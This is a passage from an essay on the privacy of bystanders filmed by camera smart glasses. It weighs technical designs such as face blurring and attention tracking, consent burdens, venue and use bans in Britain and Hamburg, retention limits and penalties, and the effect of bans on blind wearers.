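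The more basic problem is that attention doesn't imply consent. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou give the example of a wearer who asks a stranger for directions. BystandAR would take the stranger for the subject and reveal his face, although he agreed only to give directions.

### A crowded train and a family dinner

Each design assumes something about the people nearby, and the assumptions that hold among strangers on a train often fail around a family table.

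| Design | Crowded train | Family dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator light | Other passengers block the view, and those who see it may have nowhere to go | Relatives can learn what it means once and ask the wearer to stop |
| Advance refusal (I-Pic) | Protects passengers who use it, if the glasses support it | Suits relatives with a phone and a settled preference, but not a grandmother without one |
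| Hand gesture or tag | A gesture works within three meters for someone who has noticed the glasses; a tag needs planning | Easy, though less natural than saying no |
| Face blurring by default (SITARA) | Protects most people without any action, and misses more as faces multiply | Hides the family until each person registers and agrees |
| Full-body masking (MIRAGE) | Also hides clothes and build, but may miss people in the background | Leaves a video of grey rectangles |
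| Attention tracking (BystandAR) | Hides passengers the wearer ignores, but not one who answers a question | Reveals whomever the wearer is talking to, without asking |

On the train, designs that need no action from strangers work best. The wearer also loses little, since a tourist filming the view from the window seldom needs other passengers' faces. Automatic shutoff would be a poor choice because it would also stop her filming the view.

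At a family dinner, the wearer usually wants people's faces in the recording and can ask their permission. One participant in *Mind the Gap* said that telling the wearer "don't record me" is better than any app. But a nephew who dislikes appearing in videos may not want to say so in front of his aunt. If faces were blurred by default, he could decline on his phone later, and nobody at the table would have to know whether he had refused or just not answered. An adult would have to answer for a small child, and that adult may well be the person wearing the glasses.

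### Voices

All of these systems hide images but leave sound untouched, while American recording law protects private conversations far more than appearances. A system could replace a train passenger's whole body with a grey rectangle while the glasses recorded her telling a friend about a biopsy.

Recording only while the wearer is speaking would be a partial remedy, because the microphone would still pick up anyone who talked at the same time. On a train, it would catch fragments of other people's calls, which is much better than catching all of them. At a family dinner, where people constantly interrupt one another, it would catch much of the conversation.

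A stricter filter would keep only the wearer's voice. The software would compare incoming speech with a sample of that voice and drop whatever didn't match. Like face-matching software that discards strangers, it would have to process bystanders' data before discarding it, so they would depend on the device to delete their speech before transcribing it or sending it to a company. The filter would also defeat the purpose of many recordings, since a wearer who wants help remembering a conversation needs both sides of it.

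Removing other people's voices from a recording doesn't always remove what they said. If a man's glasses keep only his side of a dinner conversation with his sister, and he says, "You're leaving Tom? After twenty years?", the transcript still contains her news.

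## Rules that do not depend on each person's agreement

If a wearer's glasses can cover a passenger's body with a grey rectangle, they can protect her without anyone asking for her consent. Laws and house rules can also protect people without asking each of them. One argument for such rules is that a wearer would otherwise have too many people to ask. Another is that some forms of surveillance are wrong even when people agree to them.

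### Three hundred requests

In a hypothetical example, a woman wears recording glasses on a 40-minute commute and passes 300 people close enough for the camera to capture. If it takes 15 seconds to ask each person "My glasses are recording, do you mind?" and get an answer, asking all of them would add 75 minutes and nearly triple the length of her journey.

Fifteen seconds is also only enough time to get a yes, without explaining the device. One of the Toronto doctors needed at least two minutes to explain a scribe to a new patient, and strangers could reasonably want to know as much about the glasses.

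| People to ask (invented figures) | 15 seconds each | 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people in one photograph | 75 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 20 people sitting nearby | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 300 people on the whole commute | 75 minutes | 10 hours |

Asking for consent would also burden the people she passes. If one in ten of those 300 people wore recording glasses and asked for her consent, she would have 30 requests to answer before work, and by the thirtieth she would hardly think about her answer.

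A tourist can't ask everyone she films for consent, but that doesn't entitle her to record them, just as being unable to find a bicycle's owner doesn't entitle someone to borrow it. She could also avoid recording most of them by taking one photograph instead of filming the whole trip. The impossibility of asking everyone is, however, a good objection to a rule that would forbid filming a square because there are people in it. Someone in the background of a tourist's video loses little from being filmed, and gains more from a rule against searching for her face than from a request for consent that she has no time to consider.

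### Agreement that may not count

Selinger, a philosopher, and Hartzog, a law professor, call consent "a broken regulatory mechanism" for facial surveillance in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), even when there is plenty of time to ask. They argue that the risks to the individual are too opaque for anyone to weigh, and that individual decisions don't capture people's collective interests in autonomy and in remaining obscure.

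The collective interest is easiest to see on a station platform. Suppose 280 of the 300 people there have agreed to let strangers' glasses recognize them. To find those 280, the software has to measure all 300 faces, including those of the 20 who refused. The 20 also stand out, because nearly everyone else has a name displayed beside them.

Faces pose a greater privacy risk than other biometric data. In Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, Hartzog points out that faces, unlike fingerprints, are hard to hide and can be observed from far away, and that databases linking names to faces, such as driver's license records, already exist.

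The argument from opacity seems too broad, because it would also void consent to surgery, where patients can't foresee everything that might go wrong, and to drug trials whose purpose is to discover the risks. Face recognition can also have quite a narrow use. Suppose a blind man stores his sister's face on his glasses so that they announce her when she walks in. It would be odd to call her agreement void, since she knows him, knows the purpose and can tell him to delete it.

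The collective argument still applies when glasses recognize only a short list of friends who each agreed, because the glasses must measure strangers' faces to find the friends. But the strangers lose very little if the glasses really delete the faces that don't match. So Selinger and Hartzog are persuasive about software that looks up strangers, and much less so about glasses that recognize only these friends.

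Hartzog would probably reject that distinction. He argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that only a ban will do, since even benign uses can make people accept the dangerous ones. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, describes how this could happen. Privacy law bases its thresholds on social norms, and people get used to being watched, so each small intrusion that the law ignores, from a doorbell camera or a pair of glasses, makes the next one look normal.

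This is a prediction about habits, and the evidence on glasses is mixed. Bars banned Google Glass in 2013, and British pubs and theaters turned against its successors in 2026 as sales were climbing. In the Chinese survey of wearers and bystanders, familiarity was associated with less concern among wearers but not among bystanders. People may not adapt as readily as predicted.

### Bans by place

When a venue bans smart glasses, it protects everyone inside, including people who would never have noticed the camera. Several British venues adopted such bans in August 2026. The London restaurateur Jeremy King said he would never knowingly allow guests' privacy to suffer from anything except "the eyes we were born with", according to Bitdefender's *Meta's Ray-Bans are being banned from pubs, restaurants, and theatres*. Soho House, a chain of members' clubs, said its existing ban on filming covered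 the glasses, and ATG Theatres said it would ask audiences to take them off during shows. Some bans protect people other than those inside, such as the restrictions cinemas introduced to prevent piracy, which The Express Tribune's *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026) describes.

A house rule can forbid recording or the device itself, and the two are easy to confuse. PetaPixel's *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (2026) described an "outright ban" at Wetherspoons, a chain of more than 800 pubs. But the chain's chief executive, Tim Martin, had spoken of a general code against filming people without permission and an instinct "to say turn off the cameras". Wetherspoons later clarified the reports, according to UC Today's *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses ‘Ban’ Reports*.

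A rule against recording doesn't affect people who wear smart glasses without recording, but staff can't see whether anyone is breaking it. A ban on the glasses themselves is easier to check, though they resemble ordinary spectacles. Gizmodo's *Good Luck Banning Smart Glasses* calls such bans reasonable but close to impossible to enforce. The bans are also more of a burden than they seem, because many people have prescription lenses in their smart glasses, and a theatergoer who takes hers off may not be able to see the stage.

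Device bans are easiest to justify at pools and in changing rooms, where people are undressed and almost nobody needs a camera. Yet the rules often have gaps. According to a question to the city parliament of Winterthur, Switzerland, the rules for the city's school and sports facilities forbid pictures and sound recordings indoors but don't mention outdoor areas.

Hamburg wants to go further, and on September 2, 2026 its parliament adopted a motion to keep smart glasses out of pools, saunas and public transport (Euractiv, *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun*). The Social Democrats and Greens, who proposed it, argued that many people have no choice but to take the bus or train every day. That is a better argument than any pub has, because a customer who dislikes a pub's camera policy can go elsewhere.

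However, the motion wouldn't have helped the woman whose case its supporters cite. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hamburg wants to ban smart glasses in swimming pools and public transport*, a wearer secretly filmed her during a conversation by the Alster, a lake in central Hamburg, and the clip drew thousands of views on TikTok. The motion covers pools and public transport, not lakeside paths. TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons — patchwork bans won't fix the Meta glasses' privacy crisis* makes the same complaint about Britain's venue bans, which apply only inside the venues.

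Satvir Kaur, Britain's safeguarding minister, told the House of Commons in November that schools and clinics already have policies on safeguarding or professional conduct that bear on recording, and that NHS England and the Department for Education were looking into wearables (Black, 2026, *Mixed messages on smart glasses*). A school ban protects children, who are poorly placed to object when a teacher or classmate records them. But *How useful are smart glasses in improving accessibility in higher education?* (Nicholson-Benn, 2026) gives the example of a deaf student who uses glasses that turn speech into text. A campus-wide ban would take those away too, unless it exempted them.

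### Bans on uses

A ban on a use applies wherever the bystander is, so it would cover the woman at the Alster as well as the commuter. Face recognition is the main target. In April 2026 more than 70 groups, led by the American Civil Liberties Union, sent Meta a letter urging it to halt and publicly disavow its plan to add face recognition to its glasses, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which signed the letter (EPIC, 2026). Hamburg's motion also directs the city's government to press for a federal ban on face-recognition software in wearable devices.

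A ban on face recognition would barely affect ordinary wearers, because a tourist can film and translate without learning anyone's name. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule for millions of wearers, since a few companies write the software. But the ban would have to cover face searches wherever they run, because a ban limited to the device would miss a system like I-XRAY, in which the glasses only supplied the video.

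It would also stop the blind man's glasses from telling him his sister is there, unless the law exempted lists of people who had agreed. But the violent former husband could then still claim that his wife had once agreed. A legislature could require her to confirm her consent from her own phone and let her withdraw it at any time.

### Limits on keeping and reusing

Limits on retention and reuse protect people a device has already recorded, mainly from the vendor. Illinois's biometric privacy law, best known for requiring a written release, also includes such limits. Section 15 requires companies to publish a schedule for destroying faceprints no later than three years after a person's last dealings with the company. It also bans companies from selling faceprints, even if the person agrees. The sale ban already applies Selinger and Hartzog's idea that some permissions shouldn't count.

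These limits burden vendors most, because they lose training data. Wearers lose some old recordings, and a patient like Saucedo may lose the proof that nobody asked for his consent. Bystanders can't see whether a company has deleted anything, so the rule depends on a regulator with the power to inspect servers. The rule also doesn't stop wearers from posting a clip the day they record it.

### Penalties afterwards

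Penalties for harm are attractive because they put no burden on innocent wearers, but they protect only people who discover the recording, find out who made it and can prove it. The woman at the Alster could at least point to a TikTok account, but someone whose image stays on a stranger's phone may never learn that she has a claim.

Penalties also deter less when victims rarely discover the recordings. If victims discovered one secret recording in a hundred, and every discovery led to California's $2,500 maximum fine for a first illegal recording, the expected fine would be $25 a recording. The real chance of a fine is surely lower than one in a hundred. Penalties work best against people who publish their recordings, because publishing creates the evidence.

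The law may not cover some recording of bystanders. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, expects that Australia's new right to sue over serious invasions of privacy will not prevent the use of smart glasses in public. It adds that Victoria's state law against covert recording without everyone's explicit consent covers audio but not video alone.

### Ban the glasses or use the laws that exist

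Campaigners doubt that any of these rules is enough. Stop Smart Glasses' *Smart glasses are destroying your right to privacy* calls for an immediate ban on selling and promoting the glasses in Britain and Ireland. It cites a YouGov poll from March 2026 in which 49% of Britons supported banning them in public spaces. The group's petition had 5,399 signatures, a little over half its target, shortly before its closing date of December 9. Fight for the Future's *Ban Meta Ray-Bans & All Surveillance Glasses* asks supporters to persuade local businesses to keep the glasses out.

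The best argument for banning the sale of smart glasses is that a ban can be enforced without anyone noticing a recording. Rules about how people use the glasses depend on someone noticing, and the glasses are marketed as inconspicuous. *New campaign aims to ban smart glasses* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that some users have disabled or covered the recording light, and that critics consider Meta's July update to prevent this insufficient. A sales ban is enforced through shops, which are far fewer than wearers and easier to inspect. And if Hartzog is right about normalization, a government that waits for more evidence will find that people have stopped objecting.

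The campaigners sometimes overstate their case. The Meta glasses now on sale mostly record only when triggered, but a news aggregator's summary of BanRay.eu's *Your face is not inventory* describes them as recording continuously. That description would fit the "super-sensing" prototype much better. A sales ban would leave existing pairs in use and do little about orders from abroad.

By contrast, Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, would punish misuse under existing law and pass a comprehensive federal privacy statute instead of writing rules for one kind of device. People raised similar fears about cameras and then about camera phones, and anyone can livestream from a phone all day with no warning light. All 50 states already have laws on recording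 conversations. New York's courts bar smart glasses, but they also ban filming with a phone.

Ambrose does propose one narrow addition, a ban on black-market accessories that cover the recording light without setting off Meta's tamper detection. Lawmakers already ban signal jammers and license plate covers that defeat toll cameras. The proposal is a good idea and wouldn't burden honest wearers, though it can't help when the light stays off by design.

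The strongest version of the Foundation's position is that rules about conduct last longer than rules about particular devices. SB 1130 ran into trouble partly because its definition also covered smartwatches. A law against secretly filming people in changing rooms applies to glasses, phones and any later device. A general privacy statute could also bind the company that receives the footage, unlike a sign on a pub door.

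The claim that existing laws cover most of the problem is weak. A man in a one-party-consent state may usually film himself trying to pick up a woman on the street, and even California's all-party law protects only confidential conversations. Ambrose suggests the HIPAA Security Rule as a framework for health care, but HIPAA doesn't bind a patient wearing smart glasses in the waiting room. Until Congress passes the proposed federal statute, the Foundation's plan offers little to the women whose complaints began the argument.

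### What a ban takes from a blind wearer

Blind people can use smart glasses to read menus, departure boards and signs, and to call a sighted volunteer through Be My Eyes, according to RNIB (the Royal National Institute of Blind People), which sells the glasses. RNIB warns that they don't replace a cane or a guide dog. Carol Peers, who lost much of her vision, had trouble seeing bus numbers and recognizing signs until an optician in Greater Manchester introduced her to a pair, according to AOP's *Independent practice helps partially sighted woman regain confidence using smart eyewear* (2026).

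Hamburg argues that commuters deserve protection on buses because they can't avoid riding them. But a blind passenger can't drive, so she is the least able to avoid buses. Banning smart glasses on buses would remove them where they are most useful to her.

A phone can also read a menu aloud or call a volunteer, so a ban would take away less than some of its opponents suggest. But smart glasses don't have to be held, which matters to a person who has a cane in one hand and may need the other for a handrail.

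A ban can also hurt people it exempts. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, wrote to the Guardian in August 2026 after a week of coverage about "pervert glasses". SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) reports that most of his Ray-Ban Meta customers have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty, and that they had begun to worry strangers would assume the worst of them. Brassington has a financial interest because he sells the glasses, but the worry is plausible.

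BanRay accuses companies of marketing the glasses to disabled people to build goodwill for wider surveillance. That may well be true, but it is no reason to take the glasses from Carol Peers, who needs to read the bus number whatever Meta's motives are.

### Writing an exception

The Liberal Democrats, a British opposition party, published the most detailed proposal for such rules on November 30, 2026. Under their plan, shops could sell camera glasses only to people who had proved a visual impairment with an official certificate or an NHS low-vision assessment (Self, 2026, *Lib Dems*). Passing the glasses to anyone else would be an offence, and the lights and shutter sounds would have to be tamper-proof (Faisal, 2026, *UK Urged to Limit Camera Smart Glasses to Blind Buyers Only*). The party also wants to end data-protection exemptions that it says let companies train AI on the footage. The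 government is considering limits on settings and on sales to "certain users", but has set no timetable (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK Weighs Smart-Glasses Restrictions After MPs Raise Privacy Concerns*).

If only people with impaired vision could buy camera glasses, anyone who saw a person wearing a pair would know that the wearer had impaired vision, even though the buyer would show a certificate only once, at the shop, and no waiter would ask for it. Some wearers would welcome this because it would end the suspicion that Brassington describes, but others have spent years trying not to reveal their impairment. The plan would also shut out one of Brassington's customers if his eyesight is good. He can hardly read and uses the glasses to have letters and medicine labels read aloud.

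Exceptions at the door have the opposite problem, because they can require people to disclose a disability. Partsight, a British charity, sells a £3 lanyard with the words "I HAVE SIGHT LOSS. I USE SMART GLASSES AS A VISUAL AID" (Partsight's *Smart Glasses Visual Aid Lanyard*). It is voluntary, but if enough venues ban the glasses, a blind customer will have to wear it or argue with the staff. The lanyard also doesn't prove sight loss, since anyone can buy one, including a man who wants to film women. American rules on service dogs limit the intrusion. Staff may not demand papers or ask what the disability is, but they may ask whether a disability makes the dog necessary and what task it performs, so the owner still has to disclose having a disability.

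Only an exception open to everyone avoids disclosure altogether. A venue could admit glasses that describe a scene and then discard the picture, but forbid glasses that save or share it. Brassington's customer would qualify without explaining himself, and so would a tourist translating the menu. SB 1130 came close to this approach by excluding temporary processing from its definition of capture. Staff would need a way to see which mode the glasses were in, such as a colored light that the wearer couldn't fake, but no standard for such a signal exists.

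Even that exception would fail some blind wearers. The rule would forbid sending live video of the room to another person, which a call to a Be My Eyes volunteer does, and a blind diner may need the volunteer to tell her that the waiter has brought the wrong bill. Allowing those calls means either asking the diner why she needs them or letting every wearer make them.
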